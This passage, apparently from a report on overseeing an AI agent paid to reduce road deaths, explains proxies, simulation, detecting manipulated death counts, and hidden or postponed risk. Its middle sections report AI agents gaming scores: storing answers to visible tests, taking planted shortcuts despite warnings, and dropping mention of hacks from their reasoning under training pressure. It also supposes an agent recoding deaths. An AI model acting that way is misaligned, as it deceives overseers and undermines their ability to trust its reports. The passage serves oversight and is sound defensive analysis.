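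A study that put cameras and sensors in 100 American cars for about a year recorded 69 crashes and 761 near crashes. Guo and colleagues (2010) found that crashes and near crashes tended to occur together, but that counting near crashes underestimated the risk of some behaviour. A driver who is looking away from the road may not brake in time to avoid a crash, so what could have been a near crash is recorded as a crash.

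People survived nearly all the crashes in these studies, so the studies are weak evidence about deaths. Roundabouts have many near misses but few deaths, because vehicles move slowly and don't meet head-on. If the region's agent replaced traffic lights with roundabouts, near misses could rise while deaths fell. Widening a country road could reduce near misses but increase deaths, because people would drive faster. The overseer can reduce this problem by weighting each near miss by how fast the vehicles would have collided and keeping separate ratios for pedestrians, junctions and open roads.

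Serious injuries accumulate more slowly than near misses, but they are a more reliable measure because hospitals record them independently of the agent and they share more of their causes with deaths. If the region has ten serious injuries for every death, it will reach 184 in under six months.

### Simulating the dangerous cases more often

Crashes are rare in a simulator that copies ordinary traffic, just as they are on real roads. Importance sampling solves this problem by simulating dangerous situations far more often than they occur in real traffic and then giving each resulting crash less weight.

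Suppose that on one journey in 10,000, another driver runs a red light in front of a driverless car, and that the car crashes in a tenth of those cases and never otherwise. It therefore has one crash per 100,000 journeys. An analyst who simulated 10,000 ordinary journeys would have about a 90% chance of seeing no crash at all. If the analyst instead puts a red-light runner into half of the journeys, the car will crash about 500 times. Each of those crashes gets the weight

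real frequency ÷ simulated frequency = 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002

The weighted total is 500 × 0.0002 = 0.1 crashes in 10,000 journeys, or one in 100,000, the correct rate. Chance would usually move this estimate by no more than about 8% in either direction. The analyst would have to simulate more than 50 million ordinary journeys to get the same precision.

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a free simulator from the University of Michigan that applies this idea to whole journeys through a town. According to the paper, the simulator estimates crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulation. On a long journey, the weight is the product of the ratios at every moment, which can become extreme, as it did with a summer of heat alerts. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) explains how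 the Michigan researchers limit this. At a critical moment, they make only the most threatening vehicle more likely to do something dangerous and leave everyone else's behaviour unchanged, so most of the ratios equal one.

Sun and colleagues used TeraSim to test Autoware, a free driving program, and estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. Liu and colleagues estimated 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. More than half of the difference between these ratios arises because the papers use different human crash rates, 1.86 and 3.00 per million miles respectively. A program that crashes every few hundred miles is also an easy test of these simulation methods, because ordinary simulation would soon reveal the problem.

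TeraSim was more useful for finding how Autoware fails. In one run, a car cut in front of the Autoware vehicle, which braked to a halt and then pulled away so slowly that the car behind ran into it. Few engineers would have written a test for that sequence. In another run, a car edging into a roundabout made Autoware replan its route and get stuck. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the Michigan researchers reported it.

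Waymo has used simulation to study deaths because its road record is still too short to study them directly. In 2021, Scanlon and colleagues at the company reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. In each simulation, they replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo car. The Waymo car took the place of the driver who had started the crash in 52 simulations, and avoided the crash in all of them. It took the place of the other driver in 39 simulations, where it avoided 32 crashes and made four less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit it from behind and the result didn't change.

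The results in the 52 cases where Waymo's car replaced the driver who started the crash are unsurprising, because a car that obeys speed limits and red lights won't start a crash by speeding or running a light. The 39 cases where it replaced the other driver are better evidence of how well it responds to other people's mistakes. But the researchers began with crashes that human drivers had, so the study includes none that only a driverless car would cause. The study can help estimate how many deaths Waymo's cars would prevent, but not how many they would add.

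### What a simulator leaves out

An error in a simulation's assumptions carries over into its result. If drivers run red lights five times as often as the analyst assumed, the true crash rate is five times the estimate. Running more simulations will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

Importance sampling is also weakest on dangers that nobody anticipated. Suppose the car in the red-light example crashed once on an ordinary journey, for some unknown reason. Ordinary journeys have a weight of about 2, so that single crash would raise the estimate from 1 to 21 per 100,000 journeys. Usually the analyst won't see such a crash at all, because it is rare or the simulator can't produce it.

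Liu and colleagues report that simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. This match isn't strong evidence that the simulation is accurate, because the researchers had adjusted how often the simulated drivers made mistakes until their crashes matched the same records. A better check would be to predict the crash rate in a city whose records they hadn't used.

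The researchers also gave Autoware the exact position of every object, so their estimate leaves out crashes in which a car fails to see a pedestrian. They name two major problems: the gap between simulated and real sensors, and the difficulty of imitating human behavior over long periods. Waymo tests its software extensively in simulation, but its cars still drove into closed construction zones on freeways.

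The region's agent would be harder to simulate than a car, because its results depend on how a million residents respond over a year. If the agent cleared congestion from one road, some people would drive faster there and others would switch from the train to driving on it. The overseer can reasonably use a simulator to reject a dangerous junction design before anyone builds it, but using one to count the lives the agent saved would mean trusting its assumptions about how all those residents behave.

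### When an agent pursues the proxy

Even an accurate proxy becomes less accurate when somebody uses it to choose between plans. Suppose an agent considers 100 plans that save no lives on average. Their true effects and the proxy's errors are both normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of two lives a year. The plan with the best proxy score will seem to save about seven lives a year but will really save about 3.5, because on average half of the top plan's score is error. If the agent considers 10,000 plans, the best will seem to save about 11 lives a year and will really save about 5.5. This is regression to the mean again, and an overseer who knew the size of the errors could correct for it.

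There is no such correction when the agent finds a new way to change the proxy. Nilsson's rule describes places where drivers slowed down, usually because a speed limit fell. An agent told to reduce average speed could shorten the green lights until daytime traffic jams brought the average down by 5%. The rule would predict 19% fewer deaths, even though people who speed on empty roads at night would drive as before. The agent needn't intend to deceive anyone, because jams may be the easiest way to do what it was told.

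Online companies often face this problem when they judge a change after a week or two but care about the next six months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from 15 online platforms. One participant gave the example of an app where people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. If the company starts sending a notification every seventh day, more people will open the app on day 7, but opening it then will no longer be a sign that they will stay. Athey and colleagues make a similar point about advertising, where clicks predict purchases until somebody introduces clickbait.

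Workshop participants agreed that a change seldom helps in the short run but hurts in the long run. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) compared early predictions with two-month results in 200 tests at Netflix and found that they agreed about 95% of the time. This figure overstates how reliable the predictions were, because most tests found no significant effect on either measure. Of the changes that the early predictions would have approved, 79% also passed on the two-month results. The predictions missed about a third of all the changes that passed on the two-month results.

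The exceptions tend to involve quality. When Facebook switched off its filters against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users, they were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. An overseer who looked only at the first month would have recommended removing the filters for everyone. The platforms' good record with proxies also comes mostly from people testing one modest change at a time, so it may not carry over to an agent that searches thousands of plans for whatever improves the proxy.

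Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a proxy learned from one kind of change can be wrong about another, and that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. The region's overseer would therefore have to check the proxy against deaths again whenever the agent adopted a new approach. The region's 40 deaths a year are too few for that, but 20 regions with agents would have about 800. If speeds fell by 5% across all of them and deaths didn't fall by close to 19%, the overseer would know within a year or two to stop trusting speed as a proxy. It also helps to keep one measure, such as hospital admissions for serious injuries, out of the agent's instructions and its supplier's contract. If the measures the agent is told to improve get better and admissions don't, the agent has probably found a way to improve those measures without making the roads safer.

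## Checking whether the count was manipulated

Suppose 34 people really died on the example region's roads in the agent's first year, but someone recorded three of the deaths as a suicide, a heart attack and a fall. The region then reports 31 deaths, and under the original contract the supplier collects $6 million. Changing two of the records would have been enough. The false records also strengthen the statistical evidence that the agent works, because 31 deaths are 2.95 times as likely with a working agent as with a useless one, compared with 1.5 times for 34 deaths.

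Nobody would notice the missing deaths in the totals for other causes, because about 10,000 people die each year in a region of a million, and that number varies by about 100 by chance. The overseer therefore has to look for manipulation directly. China's experience shows how people manipulate counts and how outsiders can detect it.

### China's death ceilings

In February 2004, China's work safety regulator gave each province yearly ceilings for accidental deaths, with separate ceilings for causes such as coal mining, fires and road crashes. Officials in a province that exceeded its ceilings risked losing promotions. Some provinces later passed "No safety, no promotion" rules that put local officials at the same risk. The regulator published the provinces' figures in the People's Daily, a national newspaper. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Fisman and Wang (2017)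 collected these figures and found that reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012.

Officials had some control over which deaths counted. A road death counted towards the ceiling only if the victim died within seven days of the crash, and later deaths were recorded as natural, so officials near their ceiling had a reason to keep badly injured people alive for just over a week. A seven-day limit lowers the count even if nobody abuses it. Road statisticians usually add 8% to a seven-day count to make it comparable with a 30-day one. In the example region, that adds about three deaths a year.

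The ceilings also gave officials a reason to keep hiding deaths once they had started. Each year's ceiling was close to the number of deaths the province had reported the year before. A province that hid 50 deaths one year would have to hide about 50 the next year to report the same total, and more to report a further fall.

### How the discontinuity test works

Fisman and Wang looked for manipulation with a test that the economist Justin McCrary published in 2008. If nobody manages the count, results just below a ceiling should be about as common as results just above it. The test has four steps:

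1. For each province and year, divide the reported deaths by the ceiling. A result of 1 means the province exactly reached its ceiling.
2. Sort these ratios into narrow bands and count how many fall in each.
3. Fit one smooth curve to the counts below 1 and another to the counts above 1.
4. Extend both curves to 1 and compare their heights there. If the gap is too large to be chance, somebody has probably managed the results.

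Fisman and Wang tested 248 yearly results for total accidental deaths in China's provinces. They estimated that results just under the ceiling were about 15 times as common as results just over it, with a plausible range from about 4 to more than 50. McCrary's test measures this gap in logarithms, which gives 2.72 with a z-statistic of 4.23. Chance would produce such a result less than once in a thousand times. They found a gap in every category, and it was smallest for fires and for accidents that killed at least three people, which are harder to hide.

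The same test on deaths up to the end of September, when officials had no ceiling to meet, showed no break in any category except coal mining. In the other categories, the break therefore emerged in the last three months of the year, when officials could see how close they were to the ceiling.

Extra safety work by officials in those months would be too imprecise to explain a sharp break. An average province reported about 2,960 deaths a year, or about 740 in the final quarter, and chance would move the quarterly number by about 27. Some provinces that aimed just below the ceiling would therefore have landed just above it. Someone who decides how to classify the last few deaths can keep the reported total just below the ceiling.

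Fisman and Wang caution that the roads and mines may also have become safer. Officials might have prevented many deaths and then adjusted the final figure to be sure of passing. The test shows that somebody probably manipulated the count, but not how many deaths they hid, so we can't use it to work out how much of the 45% fall was real.

The example region alone has too few results for this test, but a national overseer could use a simple version. Suppose 20 regions have agents for five years, each with the threshold of 32 deaths and a true average of 36 a year. About 23 of the 100 yearly results should fall between 31 and 34, split fairly evenly between the two counts that pass and the two that fail. If 18 passed and five failed, a split this uneven would have about a 0.5% probability of occurring by chance. Under the improved contract's sliding scale, suppliers could still gain $1 million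 for each death they recoded, but the test would probably miss it because there would be no single threshold for results to cluster beneath.

### How hospitals' coding changes their death rates

A hospital can improve its published death rate by recording more of its patients' illnesses. Many countries use a standardised mortality ratio, which is the number of deaths divided by the number expected, times 100. Statisticians calculate the expected number partly from the illnesses that the hospital's staff record. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 deaths and the expected number is also 1,000. If staff start recording every patient's diabetes and heart disease, the same patients look sicker, and the expected number might rise to 1,100. The ratio would then fall from 100 to 91, although the same people died. The change isn't necessarily dishonest, because the earlier records may have been incomplete.

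Codes for palliative care, which is care for people with incurable illness, can have a large effect on adjusted death rates because patients who receive it are likely to die. Chong and colleagues found in 2012 that Canadian hospitals' use of these codes rose sharply after the country began publishing mortality ratios. When England's health department introduced a new mortality indicator in 2011, it took the precaution of not adjusting for palliative care. It also included deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, so a hospital couldn't improve its figure by sending dying patients home.

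Moving patients between categories can make every category look better. Lindenauer and colleagues reported in 2012 that the death rate among Americans admitted mainly for pneumonia fell from 5.8% to 4.2% between 2003 and 2009. Over the same years, hospitals increasingly recorded sepsis as the main diagnosis for patients who also had pneumonia. The death rate in that group fell too, probably because the reclassified patients were sicker than most with pneumonia but less sick than most with sepsis. The combined death rate for these two groups and pneumonia patients admitted for respiratory failure rose from 8.3% to 8.8%.

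An overseer can apply the same check by looking at everyone who died within 30 days of a crash, whatever cause the death certificate gives. The overseer also needs to protect the expected number of deaths from manipulation, as well as the recorded number. If the parties use deaths per mile, for example, the agent could lower the rate by overstating how far people drove.

### How often AI agents game a score

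The best measurements of reward hacking by AI agents come from software and data tasks, where researchers can compare the score that the agent sees with one that it doesn't. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 projects, from a small program that reads data files to a complete operating system. The agents could run visible tests that each checked one feature, but not hidden tests that combined the same features as a real user would. The researchers defined the reward hacking gap as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

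Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but the gap between their visible and hidden test scores grew with the size of the project. For every tenfold increase in lines of code, the 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps because they passed more of the hidden tests, but none eliminated the gap.

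Most of the gap between visible and hidden test scores came from poor work, and deliberate cheating was rare. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its features didn't work together. In the worst case, an agent asked to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer, submitted one that stored the answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt had produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the software that selected between attempts picked the fake because its visible score was higher.

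Showing the agents more tests didn't reliably fix the problem. When Zhao and colleagues let the agents see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often seven agents took a shortcut when one was available. Each of its three types of data-modelling task had a planted shortcut that raised the visible score but didn't work on new data. On average, two AI judges classified 57.1% of the submissions as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which recorded no experiments in more than half its runs, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

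In half the runs, the researchers warned the agents not to use such shortcuts. The overall rate was 60.2% without the warning and 54.0% with it. Most of that difference came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. Four models showed no significant change, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate was 8.3 points higher with the warning. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it made no difference.

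One reason may be that most agents already knew most of what was in the warning. For six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the runs that both judges classified as reward hacking contained signs that the agent had recognised the shortcut. An overseer therefore shouldn't rely on simply telling an agent to report honestly.

### Why other audits found much lower rates

Other researchers found far less cheating in 2026, partly because they studied newer models and partly because they counted different things. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, reviewed 3,810 runs that had passed five existing sets of tests. They counted a violation only if the record showed how the agent had cheated, that it had done so knowingly, and that the cheating was relevant to its grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, they compared models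 on the tasks that they had passed:

| Model | Tasks passed and compared | Tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Violations fell sharply in the newest models, mostly because agents no longer looked up the published solution. Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks than Fable 5, but that explains little of the difference. On the 36 tasks both models passed, Fable 5 had violations on 67%. Luo and colleagues don't conclude that the newer models are better behaved, because the published solutions may have been harder to reach in some runs. A count of zero violations in 96 tasks is also compatible with a true rate of about 3%, by the rule of three.

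*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 20 projects that would take a human expert between 40 and 400 hours. In 13.8% of 1,300 runs, the agent appeared to attempt to cheat, and in 10.2% it submitted work designed to get around the checks. None of those submissions passed. The researchers had looked for weaknesses in each task before using it and blocked known ways to cheat during the runs. They describe their rates as lower bounds because they could detect only cheating that left a trace.

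Among the models with 200 runs each, the share of runs with such a submission ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 26.0% for GPT-5.5. Yet Opus 4.7 had violations on 24% of its tasks in the SWE-Bench Pro comparison. The two studies counted differently, but a gap this wide suggests that a model's behaviour may vary greatly with the task and what it can access. BAITBENCH's 57.1% is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents cheat in general. BAITBENCH put a shortcut in every task, used older models, and counted runs in which ordinary optimisation had led an agent to the false result.

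### How far coding results apply to road deaths

Nobody can use these percentages to calculate the chance that an agent would falsify a death count. Coding agents get a score within minutes and can try again many times, while the region's agent would get one official count a year. Unlike road safety, many software tasks also have a published answer to copy. The growth of SpecBench's gap is a reason to be careful with long projects, but there is no way to convert a year of managing roads into lines of code.

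An agent's opportunity to manipulate results probably matters here too. An agent that can edit crash records, or choose which deaths to refer to a coroner, is in much the same position as a coding agent that can access its own tests. Coding agents also produced many false successes, apparently without intending to deceive. The region's agent could do the same by recording no deaths for a month when the data feed failed. The overseer has to correct the count whether or not the error was deliberate, but deliberate falsification is a much stronger reason to stop using the agent.

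### Keeping the count out of the agent's reach

Under the improved contract, the national statistics office counts the deaths and the agent can't alter the office's sources. But the agent could still influence the count by supplying evidence. If the police use the agent to draft crash reports, it could describe a driver's collapse as the cause of a crash, and a busy coroner might accept that. Police officers should therefore write these reports themselves, and coroners should reach their findings without seeing the agent's account. The overseer should also copy the relevant records every day so that it can detect later changes.

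*Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) describes similar precautions for training AI agents. The developers fixed the grading rules before each run, hid them from the model and applied them to a sealed record of what it did. They also ran invalid results through the grader to check that it gave them lower marks. An overseer could test the statistics office in the same way, by giving it old case files that include deaths someone once misclassified.

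### Matching deaths against other records

To find a few recoded deaths, the overseer has to compare names instead of totals. Investigators could list everyone whom hospitals, ambulance crews or motor insurers connected with a crash, search the death register for those who died within 30 days, and check whether the official road count includes each of them.

Suppose the investigators find 30 such deaths and the official count of 31 includes only 27 of them. The other three are the cases to examine. The official count has caught 27 out of 30, or 90%, of the deaths found from other records. If it caught the same share of all road deaths, the true total is

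31 × 30 ÷ 27 = 34.4

Statisticians call this method capture-recapture. It assumes that a death missing from one list is no more likely than any other death to be missing from the second. If both lists tend to miss the same people, such as uninsured pedestrians who die at the roadside, the true total is higher than the estimate.

Some of the three deaths may really have been suicides or heart attacks. A panel of doctors could decide each case without knowing the running total. Files from the comparison regions could be mixed in so that the doctors can't tell which cases affect the payment. Investigators should also repeat the matching for years before the agent arrived. If the official count always included 90% of road deaths, the old average was about 44.4, and the fall to 34.4 is still 22.5%. The overseer should worry if that share dropped when the agent started work.

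Hu, Baker and Baker reported this kind of comparison for China in 2011, using totals instead of names. They found that the road death rate in death registration data was about twice the rate in police figures for 2002 to 2007. The police rate fell by about a quarter over those years, while the registration data showed no clear fall.

### What random audits and second measures can catch

Random audits are likely to miss false records when there are only a few. If three of the region's 10,000 death records are false, a random sample of 500 has about a 14% chance of including any of them. Auditors would have to check about 6,300 records for a 95% chance. They should examine every death that the matching brings up and keep random sampling for larger groups of records, such as serious injuries. If someone has wrongly downgraded a tenth of the region's 400 serious injuries, a random sample of 30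 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

A measure that the agent doesn't know about, such as serious injuries, works like SpecBench's hidden tests. With 400 serious injuries a year, a real 20% improvement would reduce the count to about 320, and chance alone changes it by only about 20. If recorded deaths fell to 31 while injuries stayed near 400, the overseer should find out why. Faster ambulances could be a legitimate explanation, since they save lives without preventing injuries.

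This comparison can expose a large false improvement, but it can't detect three recoded deaths, because chance alone moves a count of 34 by about six. Hidden measures also become less useful as the agent learns about them, so the overseer should publish the results only after the verdict and keep some measures in reserve.

### Reading the agent's log

An action log records what the agent did, such as the files it opened, the changes it made and the messages it sent. The surrounding software should write the log automatically and send the overseer a copy at once, so that the agent can't edit it. A year's log would be too long for people to read in full, but Luo and colleagues' procedure shows how to narrow it down. A program marked suspicious actions, and an AI judge then read every run, including those with no marks. A second AI judge tried to overturn the first one's decision, and another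 model settled disagreements.

In the region, the program could mark every action that touched crash records or traffic counts, and every message to police, coroners or hospitals. People could then read these and a random sample of the rest. Human reviewers won't always agree. Two members of Luo's team separately judged whether the agent had passed legitimately in 39 runs, and they agreed on 34.

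Blocking one way to manipulate the count may not be enough. In one repair, Luo and colleagues removed the route an agent had used to reach a hidden answer, and replaying its actions no longer worked. But in one of seven new attempts at the task, an agent found another copy of the answer. An overseer who discovers that an agent has changed crash records should therefore check every other way the agent could influence the count.

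The log also records only what the agent did. In China, people manipulated the figures, and the supplier's staff or the region's officials could do the same without leaving a trace in the agent's log. Matching names can reveal a missing death no matter who removed it.

### How much weight to give the agent's own account

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it can help reveal whether an agent manipulated the count. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, shows that a second model that read this reasoning could catch reward hacking far better than one that saw only actions and outputs. But Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warns that the written reasoning can be incomplete.

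Training can make an agent's written reasoning much less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. By the end of training, the model used terms related to hacking 61% less often, but features of its solutions that suggested hacking were 26% more common. The share of hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

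Anyone who judged that model by its reasoning would have thought it had improved a lot, when its behaviour had got worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. An overseer should ask whether the supplier penalises this, and shouldn't treat a lack of suspicious reasoning as evidence that the count is right.

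The agent's final report deserves even less weight, because an agent might report success even if it had failed. Suppose it would report success in 95% of cases where it had reduced deaths and 80% of cases where it hadn't. A report of success is then only 1.19 times as likely if the agent reduced deaths as if it didn't. An overseer who thought there was a 25% chance that the agent had reduced deaths after seeing the 31 deaths should raise that to about 28%. If the agent instead reported failure, the overseer should lower the chance to about 8%, so a report of failure would be much more informative than a report of success.

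The agent's report is still useful as a list of claims to check. If the agent writes that it rebuilt 12 junctions and moved speed patrols to Friday nights, an inspector can visit the junctions and compare the patrol rosters with police records.

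## Checking whether the risk was hidden, moved or postponed

The agent may still have made people less safe even if investigators have matched every name and the region's count is right. For example, it might have moved fuel and chemical tankers from winding hill roads, where they often crashed, to a main road through the middle of a city. That would save eight lives a year but add a 2% chance each year of a crash that releases poisonous gas and kills 800 people.

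A 2% annual chance of 800 deaths averages 16 deaths a year. Even with the eight lives saved each year, expected deaths rise from 40 to 48 a year. But the region has a 0.98³, or about 94%, chance of going three years without the disaster, and in that case it records about 32 deaths a year. The chance of the disaster happening at least once reaches 50% only after about 34 years.

Comparison regions and audits wouldn't reveal the problem, because recorded deaths did fall and the agent caused the fall. The improved contract doesn't discourage the plan either. The supplier would expect about $11 million in three quiet years. If the disaster happened, the contract would pay nothing, whether 108 people died or roughly 900.

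### How a fund can look skilled by selling crash insurance

Investors have the same problem with fund managers. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners that sold put options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A put option pays its buyer if the index falls below a set level, so the seller, like an insurer, collects premiums and pays out after a crash. Lo set the level about 7% below the current price and applied the strategy to real prices from 1992 to 1999.

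The fund grew by 2,721%, compared with 367% for the index, and lost money in only six of 96 months. It lost 18% in August 1998 and 16% in September, but still ended the year up 87%. An investor would probably have taken this for great skill, although anyone could have followed the strategy, and a worse crash could have ruined the fund.

Lo also calculated that if the true chance of an event is 5% a year, measuring it directly to within two percentage points takes 475 years of data. By the same formula, measuring the tanker risk would take 196 years, and the estimated range would still be about zero to 4%.

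### Why fees can't separate skill from hidden risk

In *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), Foster and Young asked whether a better fee contract could keep such managers out. In their example, a manager with no skill raises $100 million and sells 111 contracts for $100,000 each. Each contract pays its buyer $1 million if a particular event with a 10% chance, such as a large rise in share prices, happens during the year. The manager keeps all the money in Treasury bills earning 4%. Nine times out of ten, the fund ends the year with $115.5 million. Otherwise it pays out $111 million and the investors have about $4.5 million left. With typical fees, he can expect to earn more than $19 million in five years, and there is a 59% chance that the fund closes at the end of that time without having crashed.

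A fair bet can't raise a fund's average value, so a manager who uses one to try to multiply the fund by G has at most a 1/G chance of succeeding. Foster and Young proved that he can use options to get exactly that chance for any record he wants to copy. For example, a skilled manager who beats the market by 3% a year for ten years multiplies the fund by 1.34 relative to the market. An imitator has a 1/1.34, or 74%, chance of producing the same record, so he can expect to earn at least 74% of the skilled manager's fees.

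Penalties don't solve this. Suppose each manager has to deposit $100 and loses it if the fund crashes. The skilled manager could have earned $34 by investing the deposit herself, so she will take the job only for a fee above $34. The imitator has a 74% chance of earning the fee and a 26% chance of losing his deposit. He breaks even with a fee of 0.256 ÷ 0.744 × $100, which is also $34, so any fee high enough to attract her will attract him too.

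Requiring managers to own part of the fund doesn't help much, because fair bets leave the average value of the imitator's share unchanged. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), the final version of Foster and Young's paper, concludes that postponing bonuses or taking them back won't stop the gaming unless investors can also see managers' positions and strategies.

### Which assumptions hold for an AI agent

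The argument relies on four main assumptions:

- Investors see only the fund's results.
- The manager can make any bet at a fair price and almost no cost.
- The imitator cares about his average earnings and doesn't mind risk.
- A skilled manager gives up more than an unskilled one by leaving money on deposit.

Matsushima (2010) showed in *Incentives in Hedge Funds* that the result can fail if the government taxes capital gains. Skilled managers then have a reason to manage other people's money, because they pay tax on the profits from investing their own, while unskilled managers have no such profits. In his model, the best fee after tax makes the manager share losses as well as gains.

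The assumption about deposits probably fails for an AI supplier as well. A company that makes a safe agent has no special way to earn more from $100 than one that makes a dangerous agent, so a deposit costs both about the same, and the company with the dangerous agent is more likely to lose it. Large enough penalties should therefore work better for agents than for fund managers.

An agent also can't buy a chosen death count on a market, so it has to find a real plan with a hidden risk, such as rerouting the tankers. However, a fair bet costs investors nothing on average before fees, while the tanker plan causes two deaths for each one it prevents.

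Foster and Young point out that a manager who wrongly believes in his own skill harms investors as much as a con artist does. An agent could be just as mistaken. Twenty years of crash records would probably include many tanker crashes on hill roads and no gas disaster in a city, so the plan would look like a pure improvement to an agent that learned from them.

The first assumption fails if the overseer can inspect the agent's actions, but a list of actions may not reveal the risk. Lo invented a second fund that held 500 stocks and disclosed every position. Its trades in one stock looked like the common strategy of buying when the price falls and selling when it rises, but they reproduced the effect of selling a two-year put option. An agent's log could be just as misleading, because orders such as changing a lorry route or retiming some traffic lights don't look dangerous individually.

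The overseer therefore has to examine the road network as the agent left it and work out how bad an accident could be. Suppose tankers now make 100,000 trips a year through the city and, judging by national records, one such trip in five million ends in a major gas release. From these figures, the overseer can calculate the 2% yearly risk within days, without waiting for a disaster.

### Testing a track record for hidden risk

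A standard significance test estimates a fund's risk from how much its returns vary, so it is easily fooled by a fund that hasn't crashed yet. Foster, Stine and Young (2011), in *A Markov Test for Alpha*, proposed a test that allows for crashes that haven't happened:

1. Subtract the interest on a safe investment from each period's return, and correct for movements in the market.
2. Calculate how much $1 would have grown at the remaining returns.
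3. Accept that the manager has skill, at the 5% level, only if the final value is at least $20.

As in the betting test for deaths, a manager with no skill has at most a 5% chance of reaching $20, no matter how he hides the risk.

This protection requires a long track record. A fund that beat the market by exactly 3% a year would need 101 years to reach $20. Foster and colleagues shorten the wait by calculating what an investor would have made by borrowing to buy more of the fund. On that basis, the investment company Berkshire Hathaway had less than one chance in a thousand of doing so well without skill. But if we chose Berkshire because it was the best of 500 stocks, the corrected figure is 47.5%.

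The test can't simply be applied to deaths, because it relies on the fact that a fund can't lose more than everything it has. A disaster can kill far more people than the agent has saved. The overseer can still ask how many quiet years it would take to rule out a hidden risk that cancels the agent's benefit of eight lives a year:

| Deaths in the hidden disaster | Yearly chance that cancels the benefit | Quiet years needed for 95% confidence |
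|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 6 |
| 60 | 13% | 21 |
| 200 | 4% | 73 |
| 800 | 1% | 298 |

If agents in twenty regions took the same risk independently, the last figure would fall to about 15 years. A single region's record is useful only for checking the risk of fairly small disasters.

### Harm moved to other people

Some hidden harm happens every year but isn't included in the count. If the agent sends lorries into the next region and eight more people die there each year, confirming that rise by counting deaths would take about as long as confirming the fall at home. The overseer can estimate the extra deaths sooner by counting lorries at the border and multiplying the extra miles by the usual death rate per lorry-mile.

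Harm can also move between groups within the region. Suppose ten of the 40 deaths each year are pedestrians, and the agent speeds up traffic, saving 12 people in cars but killing four more on foot. Total deaths fall by eight and the agent meets its target, but the government might well reject that trade-off, so the contract should specify whether any group's risk may rise. A single year with 14 pedestrian deaths would be weak evidence of such a shift, since 14 or more would occur about 14% of the time even if the risk had not changed.

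Deaths can also move to another cause. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 extra road deaths in the following year. Anyone counting only deaths in aircraft would have missed them. In the region, speed humps might prevent crashes but delay ambulances going to heart attack patients. The extra deaths would be too few to detect among the region's 10,000 a year, but longer ambulance journeys would be easy to measure.

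### Harm postponed past the deadline

An agent can also improve its result by neglecting work whose benefits come later. Suppose an agent with a three-year contract pays for speed patrols with the money for resurfacing roads. This saves eight lives a year during the contract, but the worn surfaces then kill five more people a year for the next ten years. The agent gets credit for saving 24 lives, although its decision causes 26 more deaths than it prevents over the full 13 years.

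The overseer can detect this risk without waiting ten years. Before the agent starts and again when the contract ends, engineers can measure how well the roads grip tyres, inspect the bridges, and estimate the cost of overdue repairs. The government could deduct any increase in that cost from the payment.

### Transocean's best year for safety

On 20 April 2010, Transocean's drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people, nine of them Transocean employees. In its statement to shareholders, the company still called 2010 "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history", based on two statistics. Barr (2011) wrote in *Bonuses come first at Transocean* that these statistics ignored the 11 deaths.

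Transocean (2011) told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, that its incident rate is the number of work-related injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, leaving out those that need only first aid. The rate includes deaths, but it counts each one as a single incident, the same as an injury that needs a few stitches. If a company's staff work 40 million hours a year, a rate of 0.74 means 148 incidents. Preventing nine deaths would lower the rate only to about 0.70.

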